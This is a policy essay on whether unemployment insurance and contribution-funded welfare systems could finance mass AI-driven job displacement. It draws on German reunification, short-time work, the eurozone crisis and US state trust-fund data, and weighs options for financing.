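Between 1991 and 1995 the Federal Labour Office spent about DM 205 billion in eastern Germany. Contributions from East German workers and employers covered DM 55 billion and federal taxes DM 60 billion. The remaining DM 90 billion, or 44%, came from unemployment contributions paid in West Germany. To help pay for this, the government raised the contribution rate from 4.3% to 6.8% of wages before lowering it slightly. On the standard worker's salary, the increase would be $1,500 a year, shared between worker and employer. Critics objected to funding a national task with a levy on Western wages,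 because it made labour more expensive in the part of the country that still had jobs and did not apply to income exempt from contributions.

Unemployment insurance was only one part of the public transfers to the East, which totalled DM 886 billion over the same five years, according to Boss and Rosenschon's *Public Transfers bound for funding German unification*. In 1995, the net transfer equalled about 5% of West German output and 40% of East German output. By 2009, the total had reached €1.3 trillion, and eastern unemployment was still nearly double the western rate, according to The Moscow Times' *Study Shows the High Cost Of Germany's Reunification* (2009).

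AICGS's *Twenty-five Years of German Unity* (2015) argues that extending Western benefits to the East in effect set a minimum wage that many Eastern firms could not afford. Other economists think wages mattered less, since factories with no customers would have closed at almost any wage. The argument against generous benefits is stronger for jobs that might have replaced the old ones, because few people take a job that pays about the same as their benefit.

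East Germany had two advantages that a country hit by AI would lack. West Germany, which was richer and had about four times as many people, paid the bills, and East German workers had somewhere nearby to go. More than 1.5 million people left between 1989 and August 1995, a net loss of about a million, and around half a million others commuted to jobs in the West. Most East Germans also had qualifications that Western employers could use immediately or after a short course, so most of their skills kept their value even though the factories had become worthless. AI could do the opposite, leaving firms profitable and their former employees' experience worth little.

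### How short-time work operates

Germany used short-time work long before reunification, and again in the financial crisis and the pandemic. According to *The Employment and Windfall Effects of Short-Time Work* (Kagerl, 2024), an employer that expects to lose work notifies the Federal Employment Agency and lists the employees who may be affected. Normally at least a third of its regular staff must have their hours cut. If the employees have elected a works council, it has to agree. The employer then has three months to report the hours each person lost in a given month, and the agency reimburses it for the benefit it paid them. The benefit replaces the same share of lost take-home pay as German unemployment benefit, usually 60%.

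Suppose a firm with ten standard workers, each taking home $3,333 a month, loses 40% of its orders. It could dismiss four, and the agency would pay each $2,000 a month in unemployment benefit, or $8,000 in all. Or it could cut everyone's hours by 40%. Each worker would then take home $2,000 from the firm and $800 from the agency, which is 84% of normal pay. The agency would again spend $8,000, but nobody would lose their job, and the firm would have its trained staff when orders returned.

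The public cost is the same only if the firm would have dismissed those four people. If it would have kept them anyway, perhaps because skilled staff are hard to replace, the agency has spent $8,000 a month without saving any jobs. Economists call this a windfall. The number of jobs saved is therefore much harder to estimate than the number of people supported.

In 2009, German output fell by about 7% with no substantial loss of jobs. According to The Local, a news site, the German Institute for Employment Research calculated that shorter hours had saved up to 1.2 million jobs that year, about 400,000 of them through short-time work and the rest through measures such as less overtime and shorter regular weeks. Hours fell by 3%, and the estimate assumes that employers would otherwise have cut jobs by the same proportion, which is 1.2 million of Germany's roughly 40 million workers.

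A second estimate, from a model of the German economy, is that the automatic part of the scheme saved 466,000 jobs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Can reducing working hours save jobs?* (2013). The two figures are close, but a column on the economics site VoxEU notes that other studies are less favourable. Kagerl adds that earlier studies comparing individual German firms found no clear effect on employment.

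Estimates for 2020 vary more. IamExpat, a website for foreigners in Germany, reported an estimate from the IMK, a research institute close to the trade unions, that short-time work had saved 2.2 million jobs. Kagerl puts the number at up to 500,000. He matched firms that used the scheme with similar firms in the same narrow industries that did not, and found that the firms using it had 3% to 4% more staff in that year. The difference vanished soon after they left the scheme, mainly because people then resigned.

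Short-time work supported 8.75 million jobs at some point in 2020, and at most about one in 17 of them would have disappeared without it. In full-time equivalents, the share is closer to one in seven. Kagerl's calculation may understate the benefit because it leaves out wider effects, such as supported workers' spending that kept other businesses open. The scheme was easier to enter than usual, since firms could qualify when only 10% of their staff needed shorter hours. Unlike in 2009, less productive firms were more likely to use it.

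Even the low estimate looks fairly good compared with the United States, where unemployment reached nearly 15% even though Congress supplemented benefits and offered firms forgivable loans for keeping their staff. But many of the Americans who lost their jobs later returned to their old employers, so the results of the two approaches ended up closer than the peak unemployment rates suggest.

### Why short-time work suits a pause

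Short-time work is useful when the old job will come back, because it spares the worker a job search and the firm the cost of hiring and training. If the job will not come back, the payment delays the worker's move to another employer, and neither the worker nor the firm has a reason to speed it up. The worker in the example earns 84% of normal pay for 60% of the hours, which is far more than an unemployed person gets and more than the $42,000 job would pay.

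In 2012 Germany doubled the maximum duration of short-time work payments from six months to twelve. *Short-Time Work Extensions* (Brinkmann, Jäger and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence that this prevented unemployment. If anything, fewer workers moved to other firms. Firms without the extension cut wages instead, relative to firms that had it, so the extra months worked mainly as a wage subsidy. The 2025 version of the paper used records from 2009 to 2021 and found that more workers left when firms ran out of entitlement. Almost all of them went straight to another employer, even where jobs were scarce, which means they could have moved earlier.

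Even so, governments keep extending short-time work. During the pandemic, Germany let firms use it for longer and raised the benefit for people who stayed on it for several months. In *Short-time work during the COVID-19 crisis*, Fitzenberger and Walwei credit these changes with giving firms some certainty when nobody knew how long the crisis would last. From January 2025, with its manufacturers in a long decline, Germany again doubled the maximum duration, from 12 months to 24. This extension is reasonable if manufacturers' orders return, but hard to defend if they have moved to China for good.

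AI would pose the same problem. Suppose that software takes over 40% of the work of a firm's ten bookkeepers. Two years of short-time work would keep all ten employed, on most of their pay, in an occupation that may need only three of them by the end. A government could require them to train during the hours they no longer work, but when Germany encouraged this in the former East in 1991, only 7% of short-time workers there were on a course at the end of the year. Germany also has a separate short-time work scheme for firms that are restructuring, but it is tiny by comparison. A sensible rule for AI would be to limit short-time work to a short period, perhaps six months, and then to support workers directly rather than their existing jobs.

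### Southern Europe after 2010

Between 2008 and 2013 Spain lost about one job in six, first in construction and then almost everywhere. Unemployment reached 26% there and passed 27% in Greece. Unemployment insurance provided most of the support in Spain, where a long-serving worker could draw benefits for two years. Italy relied more heavily on its short-time work scheme. According to Kagerl, research on the Italian scheme found large effects on employment that disappeared once the payments ended. It also suggested that in a persistent slump such support can keep workers from moving to better firms.

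At first the stabilisers worked as intended, and deficits grew. Then lenders began to doubt whether the governments could repay. In 2010 Greece could no longer borrow at a tolerable rate and had to accept conditional loans from other eurozone countries and the International Monetary Fund. Portugal followed in 2011. In July 2012 the Spanish government was paying more than 7% on ten-year debt. For a government that has to borrow or refinance a quarter of GDP, a rise in interest rates from 3% to 7% costs an extra 1% of GDP each year.

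Spain, Portugal and Greece cut unemployment benefits while unemployment was still rising. Spain had replaced 70% of a worker's previous pay for six months and 60% after that. For new claims from July 2012, it lowered the 60% rate to 50%. Ignoring the cap on benefits, the standard worker would lose $1,500 over nine months of unemployment, and someone out of work for the full two years would lose $9,000. Portugal lowered its maximum benefit and reduced payments after six months. Greece cut its minimum wage by 22%, and the flat unemployment benefit, which lasted at most a year, fell with it from about €460 to €360 a month.

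Dolls, Fuest and colleagues estimate that by 2011 tax rises and benefit changes had halved the share of income shocks that eurozone governments absorbed. Spain did not regain its 2008 level of employment until the early 2020s.

### What separated the systems that bent from those that broke

The generosity of a country's welfare state does not explain the difference. Sweden made small cuts to one of the most expensive welfare states in the world, while Greece made deep cuts to a meagre unemployment benefit. Low debt does not explain it either, since Spain owed much less than Germany in 2007, relative to the size of its economy.

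| | Who lent or paid when revenue fell | Where new jobs came from | What happened to benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Sweden | Lenders, until both governments cut their deficits | Exports, after their currencies fell | Lower rates and stricter rules, partly reversed in Sweden |
| East Germany | West German taxpayers and contributors | Construction and services, and the West | Western levels kept, special programmes wound down |
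| Germany, 2009 and 2020 | Lenders, at low interest rates | Mostly the old employers | Longer and easier access to short-time work |
| Spain, Greece and Portugal | Lenders, then other governments with conditions | Few sources for several years | Cuts during the slump |

Finland and Sweden could let their currencies fall and recover through exports. Spain and Greece shared a currency with Germany, so they could make their exports cheaper only by cutting wages, which reduced tax revenue and spending at home. They also had no central bank of their own that could buy their debt, and the European Central Bank promised to step in only in the summer of 2012. Denmark, which had sound finances in 2008, kept its benefits largely intact through the same crisis until it chose to shorten how long they lasted.

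The United States borrows in its own currency and has a central bank that can buy its debt, so it is better placed than Spain was. But the states run unemployment insurance, and most of them must balance their budgets. A national shock would push them towards cuts like those in Florida and North Carolina unless the federal government covered the cost. Wyden's bill would require it to do so for extended benefits.

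Exports and emigration would offer less relief in an AI shock. Countries cannot all recover by exporting more at the same time, and if software displaced office workers everywhere in the same few years, no richer neighbour would have jobs to spare. Even with both options available, Nordic employment was still more than a tenth below its old level after eight years, so a two-year benefit would have been too short for many of the people who lost their jobs.

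In all these crises, employment fell and so did output, by a third in East Germany, leaving governments with less to share out just when more people needed help. But if firms replace staff with AI because it does the work more cheaply, the country as a whole should produce at least as much as before. The money to support displaced workers would exist, but more of it would be in profits and less in wages, which Germany taxed heavily to pay for reunification.

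## Who pays when payrolls shrink?

A fund that pays unemployment benefits out of contributions on wages has a simple budget. Suppose E people are in work at an average wage w and pay a share c of it into the fund. The fund pays U unemployed people a share r, the replacement rate, of the average wage w₀ that they used to earn. It breaks even when

c × w × E = r × w₀ × U

If wages have not changed, w and w₀ cancel out, and the contribution rate that balances the fund is

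c = r × U / E

With a replacement rate of 60% and unemployment at 5%, the required contribution rate is 0.6 × 5/95, or 3.2% of wages. A claimant who used to earn the standard worker's $60,000 a year gets $3,000 a month, funded by 19 contributors paying about $158 each. At 10% unemployment, there are only nine contributors per claimant, and each pays about $333. The rate more than doubles when unemployment doubles because everyone who starts drawing benefits also stops contributing.

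| Unemployment rate | Contributors per claimant | Balancing rate | Cost as a share of national income | Balancing rate if wages have fallen by 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.2% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 6.7% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| 15% | 5.7 | 10.6% | 6.0% | 11.8% |

A charge of 6.7% on wages comes to 3.8% of national income, because wages are only part of that income. The American labour share was 57% in 2023, according to ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*.

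The last column shows what happens when wages fall but benefits are still based on the old wages. Suppose output stays the same, competition for the remaining jobs pushes wages down by 10%, and employers keep the difference as profit. The fund pays out as much as before but collects 10% less, so at 10% unemployment the balancing rate rises from 6.7% to 7.4%. The benefits still cost 3.8% of national income, so the country can afford them as well as before, but the wages that fund them are smaller. The balancing rate also rises if the displaced workers were well paid. If they had earned 50% more than the people still in work, it would be 10% at 10% unemployment.

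Part of this problem fades, because a German unemployment claim usually lasts at most 12 months and people laid off later receive benefits based on the lower wage. The time limit is also part of the reason Germany's contribution rate is only 2.6%.

### Stabilizer inversion

*When Stabilizers Destabilize* applies this logic to Germany. It models three scenarios in which artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human work, replaces 10%, 50% or 70% of white-collar workers, and traces the costs through the existing welfare system. Spending on unemployment doubles in the 10% scenario and would take more than 60% of the federal budget in the 50% scenario. The paper coins the term "stabilizer inversion" for a system that cushions recessions but adds to the damage when job losses are permanent, because benefit spending grows while contributions shrink.

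The argument depends on the shock being structural, because after a recession the fund's deficit closes by itself as claimants go back to work and start contributing again. It also depends on today's rules staying in force, which they surely would not if following them took 60% of the budget. The paper does not forecast when such AI will arrive.

The paper calls its middle scenario "moderate", which could mislead. Germany's federal budget is roughly €520 billion, so 60% of it is about €310 billion. If each claimant cost €25,000 a year, including health and pension contributions, that would support about 12 million people, more than a quarter of those now in work. By comparison, Finland lost 17% of its jobs in the 1990s and East Germany more than a third. The 10% scenario is closer to actual forecasts. If office jobs are about half of German employment, it would remove one job in twenty.

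After a year, much of the cost would move from the contribution fund to the tax-funded minimum income. This program already supports 5.2 million people and costs €52 billion a year, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank. That cost is about a tenth of the federal budget. A fund that limits benefits to 12 months can therefore return to balance while the people it used to support are still out of work.

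Whether the insurance fund steadies the economy or deepens the slump depends on how the government handles the fund's deficit. If the fund can borrow, claimants keep their benefits and go on spending, and contributors pay no more than before. If it has to raise contributions at once, as Finland did in the 1990s, it takes money from workers during the slump and makes them more expensive to employ just as software gets cheaper. The German Council of Economic Experts' *Social Insurance Under Pressure to Reform* (2026) cites an estimate that each permanent rise of one percentage point in the contribution rate lowers German output by about 0.2% after ten years, with employers and workers sharing the burden almost equally. On that estimate, raising the rate from 3.2% to 6.7% would lower output by about 0.7%, a much smaller loss than the one from the layoffs themselves.

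### Why growth could still improve the budget

Dynan and colleagues reach a far more reassuring result for the United States. They start from the official projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in thirty years, then add four AI boom scenarios.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Jobs | Who gets the extra income | Federal debt after 30 years, against the projection |
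|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | No change | Everyone, in proportion | 39% of GDP lower |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | No change | The top fifth | 49% lower |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 0.5 points | Unemployment 1 point higher, participation 1 point lower | The top fifth | About 49% lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | Unemployment 2 points higher, participation 4 points lower | Owners of capital in the top fifth | 49% lower |

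In the harshest scenario the economy ends up 35% larger than it would have been, so despite the lost jobs, the debt ratio rises less than it otherwise would, to about 126% of GDP. Productivity growth gets twice the boost it does in the second scenario, but debt ends up at the same level because the federal government taxes capital more lightly than labor. Dynan and colleagues assume that the top fifth of households generally pay 25.9% on their income but only 15% on the extra capital income. They get the 15% by averaging a rate of about 10% on returns to new investment with 28% on existing assets and exceptional profits, then allowing for tax evasion. If the extra income had gone to workers and owners alike, debt would have been lower by 94% of GDP.

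Most of the improvement, however, comes from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. In the first scenario, this accounts for 30 of the 39 points, while rising revenue as a share of GDP accounts for only 2. Pensions already in payment follow prices, for instance, so they fall behind when wages and profits accelerate. Dynan and colleagues warn that the gain may be "at least partly illusory", since Congress has in practice kept revenue and most spending outside the big benefit programmes roughly in line with GDP. Congress also could not use the saving to pay for better unemployment insurance for displaced workers and still count it as a reduction in debt.

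The job losses themselves cost almost nothing in these scenarios, because Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers or machines make up the lost output and do not estimate the extra spending on benefits. The third scenario has 3 million more people out of work or out of the labour force at any one time. If half of them drew $15,000 a year in benefits, the cost would be about $22 billion. That is small next to the federal budget but more than half of what states now pay in regular unemployment benefits.

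The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that favours rapid adoption of AI, argues that the tax base is safe because displaced workers will mostly move into other occupations, as they have before. In its simple model, the labour share would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year, and then to 21% by the tenth year, to reduce total American tax revenue below its starting level of about $4.7 trillion. Over the past 73 years the labour share has fallen by an average of only 0.1% a year.

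Checking only whether revenue matches its starting level after ten years is a soft test. Revenue in the model grows by about 4% a year when the labour share is stable, so flat revenue would end the decade a third below that path, while prices, wages and benefits would all have risen. But ITIF counts the tax lost on wages without adding the tax that owners of capital would pay on their larger profits, so it overstates the losses. The method still gives a useful rule of thumb. With labour taxes averaging 17%, a five-point fall in the labour share costs the government about 0.85% of national income. A whole tax system could bear that loss, but it would be harder to bear for a fund financed only from wages.

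### How total revenue can rise while a fund runs dry

A worked example shows how both camps can be right. Suppose an economy has a national income of $100, made up of $57 in wages and $43 in profits. The government taxes wages at 20% and profits at 15% for general purposes. Unemployment is 5%, and a separate 3.2% contribution on wages funds benefits worth 60% of a worker's previous wage. AI then raises output by 10%, doubles unemployment to 10%, cuts the wage bill to $52 and raises profits to $58.

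| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $100.00 | $110.00 |
| General taxes on wages and profits | $17.85 | $19.10 |
| Unemployment contributions at the old rate | $1.80 | $1.64 |
| All revenue | $19.65 | $20.74 |
| Unemployment benefits due | $1.80 | $3.60 |
| Gap in the unemployment fund | $0.00 | $1.96 |

Total revenue has risen by more than 5%, as ITIF would predict, but the unemployment fund can pay less than half of the benefits it owes. To close the gap on its own, the fund would have to raise its rate to 6.9%. If the treasury gave the fund all $1.25 of its extra revenue, it could cover the remaining $0.71 by raising the tax on profits from 15% to a little over 16%. If the treasury had already promised the $1.25 to schools and hospitals, it would have to raise the tax on profits to 18.4%.

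Those schools and hospitals are a serious competitor for the money. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, modelled the budgets of the 27 EU countries, where governments tax labour more heavily than capital and pay for most health care and education. They write the deficit, before interest, as

deficit = G − t(L) × L − t(K) × (1 − L) − t(C) × (1 − G) − other items

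All amounts are shares of the economy's output. G is spending on public services, L is the labour share, and the three tax rates apply to labour income, capital income and private consumption. When L falls, income shifts from labour to capital, which is taxed at a lower rate, so G would also have to fall to keep the deficit unchanged.

In one study's main scenario, machines take over another 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each automated task at first costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%, but the deficit rises by nearly 1% of output if public services keep up with what people want as they get richer, almost entirely because the tax base weakens. If governments freeze the real amount of public services, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. Services could grow by 7.3% without increasing the deficit, but meeting demand would require 11.3% growth.

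Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone stays employed, so they leave out the effect of job losses, which matters most here. Higher spending on unemployment benefits would increase the deficit. Benefits that follow prices or wages, as most do, would reduce it because they would grow more slowly than output. In every EU-wide scenario, this saving is larger than the rise in the deficit. So a government could balance its budget by letting the incomes of pensioners and claimants fall behind everyone else's. The model's results also get worse when foreigners own the capital, because income paid abroad escapes consumption tax and some or all of the capital tax. The deficit can then rise even if public services don't grow. Most countries buy their AI from American or Chinese companies, so they should take this case seriously.

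The two camps also differ on timing. In the harshest American scenario, output is only 9% higher after ten years, and the job losses build up over three decades. A fund facing mass layoffs in the first two years needs the money long before most of that growth arrives.

### The reserves of American states

American unemployment insurance illustrates this well because each state has its own fund, and most of the funds have small reserves. States keep their payroll tax receipts in accounts at the US Treasury and are supposed to save in good years, but no federal rule sets a minimum balance. The recommended reserve is enough to pay benefits for a year at the average cost of the three most expensive years of the past twenty. At the start of 2020, 31 states met that standard, but only 18 did at the start of 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund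 Solvency Report 2026* (2026).

The pandemic shows how slowly revenue reacts. The figures, from the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Outlook*, exclude the emergency programmes that Congress paid for.

| Fiscal year | Unemployment rate | Regular state benefits | State collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3.7% | $26.9 billion | $34.6 billion |
| 2020 | 7.3% | $125.3 billion | $36.9 billion |
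| 2021 | 6.0% | $61.3 billion | $50.4 billion |
| 2022 | 3.8% | $22.2 billion | $59.3 billion |
| 2025 | 4.2% | $38.2 billion | $45.4 billion |

Benefits more than quadrupled in a year, while collections rose by 6%. The states covered the gap by drawing down their reserves and borrowing from the federal government, with loans peaking at $54.7 billion in April 2021. Collections were highest in 2022, when unemployment had already come back down, though some of the money counted in 2021 and 2022 came from other sources, including federal relief funds. This was the opposite of inversion, because the states kept paying benefits through the slump and charged employers for them afterward. It worked because the federal government lent freely and the jobs came back.

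Repayment is slow even then. At the end of 2013, more than four years after the previous recession, states still owed about $30 billion to the federal government and private lenders. They finished repaying it only by the end of 2019, a few months before they needed to borrow again. The federal account that makes the loans also ran short and owed the government's general fund $15 billion at the end of fiscal 2025, so general taxpayers already back a system that employers are supposed to finance.

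State unemployment reserves totaled $75.3 billion at the end of 2025, against $21.4 billion in federal loans. California owed almost all of that debt. It last met the recommended standard for reserves in 1990. A CalMatters commentary (2025) attributes the shortfall to a sharp increase in benefits about 25 years ago, which used up a surplus just before the 2008 recession. The state then had to borrow about $10 billion and never rebuilt its reserves. For each year a state's loan goes unpaid, federal law raises the federal unemployment tax on its employers by 0.3 percentage points. Californian employers have paid an extra $5.97 billion so far, according to CalTax's *UI Fund Debt Projected to Reach $22 Billion* (2026). The state's debt varies during the year because the tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's pay, so most of it comes in during the spring. The debt was $18.3 billion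 in May, when AEI (2026) described a bill that would make indebted states repay their loans before spending flexible federal money on anything else. California expects to owe $22 billion by the end of the year.

California's unemployment tax also applies only to the first $7,000 of a worker's pay. An employer taxed at 3.4% pays $238 a year per worker, whether the worker earns $30,000 or $150,000. The state's maximum benefit, $450 a week for 26 weeks, totals $11,700, or about 49 years of those payments. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wants states to set the taxable amount at a fixed share of the average wage, so that revenue grows along with benefits. This is the most conventional reform proposed and would help in any recession.

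The reserves would not last long in a fast AI shock. If McKinsey's 11 million displaced workers each drew the average benefit of $469 a week for 26 weeks, the total would be $134 billion, or $67 billion a year if spread over two years. States expect to take in only about $6 billion more than they pay out in 2026, so the extra claims would use up the national reserve in about 15 months. Some states would run out sooner, because one state cannot spend another's savings. Spread over ten years, the same claims would cost $13 billion a year, and the reserves would last about a decade. These estimates don't account for the contributions that displaced workers' employers would stop paying, or for the many displaced workers who would find a job within 26 weeks.

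### Germany's contributions before any AI shock

German social insurance contributions are already rising, independently of AI, because the baby boomers are retiring. The number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age will rise from 39 in 2024 to 51 by 2035. Workers and employers together pay 42.3% of wages, up to a ceiling, for pensions, health care, long-term care and unemployment insurance, compared with 35.6% in 1990. The German Council of Economic Experts projects 45.4% for 2030 and 49.7% for 2040 if the law does not change. *Eine Agenda 2035* (2026), from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, projects that the total will pass 50% within ten years. The funds will be more than €50 billion short as early as 2027, according to Küsters and Kullas in *Social Reforms in the AI Transformation*, a paper for the Centre for European Policy.

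An AI shock would come on top of this. If unemployment in 2030 rose from 5% to 10% and the balancing rate for unemployment insurance rose by 3.5 points, as in the formula, the total would be about 49%, close to what the Council expects for 2040.

The other social insurance funds are more exposed, since unemployment insurance accounts for only 2.6 points of the 42.3% total contribution rate. If displacement cut the wage bill by 5%, the total rate would have to rise to 44.5% just to maintain the funds' current spending, before any extra unemployment benefits. German pensions follow wages, so pensions would be lower than otherwise and offset some of that increase, but health spending would not fall automatically. Looking only at unemployment benefits therefore understates the financial risk to a contribution-based welfare state.

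The Council hopes for the reverse, and lists AI among the investments that could raise productivity, and with it wages and contributions. That reasoning is sound as long as the gains go to wages, but if they go to profits, the contribution funds receive little of the added output.

### Where the money could come from

General revenue is the quickest remedy, since the treasury can cover the fund's deficit. German taxpayers already do this for pensions, and federal payments to social insurance came to 3.2% of GDP in 2024. The Council would limit these payments to benefits that serve society as a whole, such as pension credits for raising children. It argues that using taxes just to hold down contribution rates would only shift the burden and make it harder to see who is responsible. One of its five members, Achim Truger, rejects the priority the others give to holding down contributions and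 warns of social hardship from the cuts they propose.

Mass displacement is arguably a task for society as a whole, since nobody set the contribution rate with it in mind and employees did no more to cause it than anyone else. German critics said much the same about reunification, which western wage contributions helped to fund. A government could write this principle into law by capping the contribution rate and having the treasury cover any shortfall. With a cap of 3.2%, the treasury would pay 2.0% of national income at 10% unemployment. However, workers would have a weaker sense that they had earned the benefit by paying for it.

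Governments could also collect contributions on income other than wages. The Council opposes this for unemployment insurance and pensions, because those benefits replace wages and investment income does not disappear when somebody loses a job. It thinks the idea is more workable for health and long-term care, where benefits depend little on past earnings. Ordinary taxes on capital would avoid the Council's objection. Dynan and colleagues list a higher corporate tax rate, a higher top rate of income tax and an end to the rule that lets heirs avoid tax on gains made before they inherited. They note that higher taxes on capital discourage investment and that capital can move abroad. ITIF adds that semiconductor and pharmaceutical firms pay for research out of their profits, and that China is investing heavily.

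These costs depend on the size of the tax increase. In the worked example, closing the gap would require raising the tax on profits by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. An increase of that size is unlikely to determine whether anyone builds a data centre, and the alternative is to more than double the contribution on wages. Dynan and colleagues mention proposals to abolish payroll taxes instead, which would cut the cost of employing people by roughly 15%. General revenue would then have to pay for Social Security and Medicare as well.

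Governments collect consumption taxes where people spend their money, so companies cannot escape them by moving abroad. Korinek and Lockwood, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, expect the capital share of income to approach 100% eventually and governments to rely increasingly on these taxes. A tax that exempted moderate spending would fall mostly on the owners of capital. Without an exemption, displaced workers would pay part of the tax that funded their own benefits.

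Others want to tax AI itself. In *Token Taxes*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) propose a surcharge on each use of an AI model, collected by the seller. (Developers usually charge by the token, a chunk of text a few letters long.) If a firm replaced the standard worker with AI that costs $18,000 a year, the figure used earlier for the layoff model, a 10% surcharge would raise $1,800 a year. That would nearly replace the contribution lost with the job, which was about $1,900 (3.2% of $60,000). But nine months of benefits at 60% of the old wage cost $27,000, or 15 years of the surcharge. The revenue would also shrink as AI got cheaper. A tax on AI could replace some of the lost contributions and slow automation a little, but it could not pay for a sudden wave of claims.

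Dynan and colleagues criticize taxes that apply only to AI companies, because they require defining what an AI company is or working out how much of a firm's profit comes from AI. They also consider public ownership of shares as a way to give the government part of the gains. The government could buy a modest amount now and set a rule to start larger purchases if the capital share of income passed a certain level.

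Küsters and Kullas propose a rule of this kind for contributions. German law would require regular checks on whether AI was shifting the wage share or the contribution base, and a change beyond a set threshold would automatically start a review. They also want statisticians to publish separate accounts for AI, as well as early-warning indicators on hiring and pay in exposed occupations, because AI tends to slow hiring before it causes layoffs. *When Stabilizers Destabilize* also proposes "adaptive fiscal triggers", along with alternative financing and a universal basic income as a complement.

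A review could start years of argument, because statisticians publish the wage share late and revise it, and it also moves with interest rates, oil prices and the business cycle. A threshold that triggered a payment from the treasury would do more than a review. It could be based on the contributions themselves, which German employers pay every month. If receipts per adult fell by, say, 3% over a year while national income grew, the treasury would make up the shortfall, and nobody would have to prove that AI was the cause.

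## Who is covered, and how fast does help arrive?

Even a well-funded unemployment insurance program helps only the people who qualify, and most unemployed Americans receive nothing from it. Some have used up their benefits, some never applied, and others have never had a job.

### People nobody hired

A 23-year-old who finishes an accounting degree just as firms stop taking trainees has no past wage or contribution record, so unemployment insurance and wage insurance usually pay her nothing. If AI caused the white-collar hiring gap that the Burning Glass Institute measured, people like her have borne much of the harm so far.

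In July 2025, 13.4% of unemployed Americans were looking for their first job, the highest share since 1988, according to Axios' *Gen Z is facing a job market double-whammy* (2025). The share had fallen to 10.8% by April 2026, according to FRED's *New Entrants as a Percent of Total Unemployed*. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that between December 2023 and November 2025, weaker hiring raised unemployment by 0.49 percentage points and increased firing raised it by 0.40.

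Several countries pay new entrants anyway. The table shows roughly what this graduate could claim in 2026 if she were single and had no savings.

| Country | Monthly payment | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | $2,400 for three months, then $1,700 | Fund membership, one year at most |
| Australia | About $1,150 | Means test, no time limit |
| Finland | About $900 | Parents' income can count if she lives with them |
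| Germany | About $650 plus rent | Means test, which includes her parents if she lives with them |
| Britain | About $450 plus help with rent | Means test, five weeks' wait |
| France | Usually no minimum income before 25 | Smaller allowance for joining a youth programme |
| United States | No unemployment benefit | |

Denmark is unusual in treating new graduates as insured workers. To qualify for benefits, an ordinary member of an unemployment fund must have earned DKK 286,632 (about $44,000) over three years, according to a-kasser.dk's *Unemployment Insurance in EU->Denmark*. Graduates of a recognised course of at least 18 months are exempt from that test (OECD, *Unemployment insurance for graduates*), and those who joined a fund a year before graduating skip the usual month's wait. MA-kasse (2026), one of the funds, charges students nothing, and they make up 18,000 of its 87,000 members.

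Denmark's terms for graduates were more generous until May 2023, when the government cut the maximum duration from two years to one and introduced the lower rate that applies after three months, according to a-kasser.dk's *Options for graduates after 1 May 2023*. At 2026 rates, these changes reduced the maximum total benefit for a childless graduate under 30 from about $58,000 to about $22,000. Senator Wyden's proposed jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week would normally total $6,500.

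An American allowance for new entrants would be affordable. If they make up 10.8% of roughly 7 million unemployed people, paying all of them $250 a week throughout the year would cost about $10 billion, a little over a quarter of what states spend on regular benefits. Some of the money would go to teenagers living with well-off parents, and critics could fairly object to insuring people against losing jobs they never had. A means test would exclude those teenagers but add paperwork.

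### Freelancers and people between contracts

Self-employed people are hard to insure because nobody dismisses them. A freelance translator whose orders halve when clients switch to AI still has a business, though it earns less. Denmark lets the self-employed join an unemployment fund, but they normally have to close the business before they can claim. Germany lets founders keep their unemployment insurance if they apply within three months of starting out, but few do. France introduced an allowance of about €800 a month for six months after a business fails, but it has reached only a small fraction of the people the government expected. All three schemes suit a sudden bankruptcy better than a gradual loss of clients.

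A temporary federal programme in the United States, Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, covered workers whom the ordinary unemployment system left out. At its peak in August 2020 it paid 14.6 million people, half of everyone on unemployment benefits, according to Traub (2025) in *Boosting Economic Resilience*.

People on short contracts may pay into unemployment insurance for years without qualifying for benefits. In Germany, somebody who gets one three-month contract a year has at most nine months of contributions in any 30-month period, but needs 12 to qualify. In the United States, the earnings needed to qualify ranged from $130 to $4,860 across the states in 2016, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Unemployment Insurance Eligibility, Replacement and Takeup Rates across the U.S.* (2026).

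Recent hires can also miss out because states typically count earnings only from the first four of the last five completed quarters. A contractor who started in January and lost the work in late June would have worked for almost six months but have no earnings that count. Many states now let applicants use more recent quarters instead, and Traub cites a study in which this change was associated with a 16.5% rise in the share of unemployed people receiving benefits.

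### Why American claims stayed flat

In the second quarter of 2026, 24% of unemployed Americans received unemployment benefits, compared with between 35% and 40% until the early 2000s, according to Marketplace's *Do low jobless claims tell an accurate story anymore?* (2026). Traub reports that in 2024 the share was below 9% in Kentucky and nearly 59% in Minnesota. If every state had matched Minnesota, another 2.4 million people would have received benefits that year.

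Coverage from unemployment insurance alone is patchier in Europe than its reputation suggests. In 2018 the OECD estimated that fewer than one in three unemployed people across its member countries received unemployment benefits. The share was among the highest in Austria, Belgium and Finland and among the lowest in Italy, Poland and Slovakia. In Germany, only about a third of the roughly 3 million registered unemployed come under the insurance system. Most of the others can fall back on a tax-funded minimum income, which has no real equivalent for childless adults in the United States.

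Between January 2025 and February 2026, the number of unemployed Americans rose from 6.87 million to 7.57 million, while the number receiving state unemployment benefits stayed at about 1.85 million, according to NELP's *UI Benefits Have Not Kept Up with the Rise in Unemployment* (2026). The share receiving benefits fell from about 27% to 24%. If it had held steady, about 190,000 more people would have been receiving benefits.

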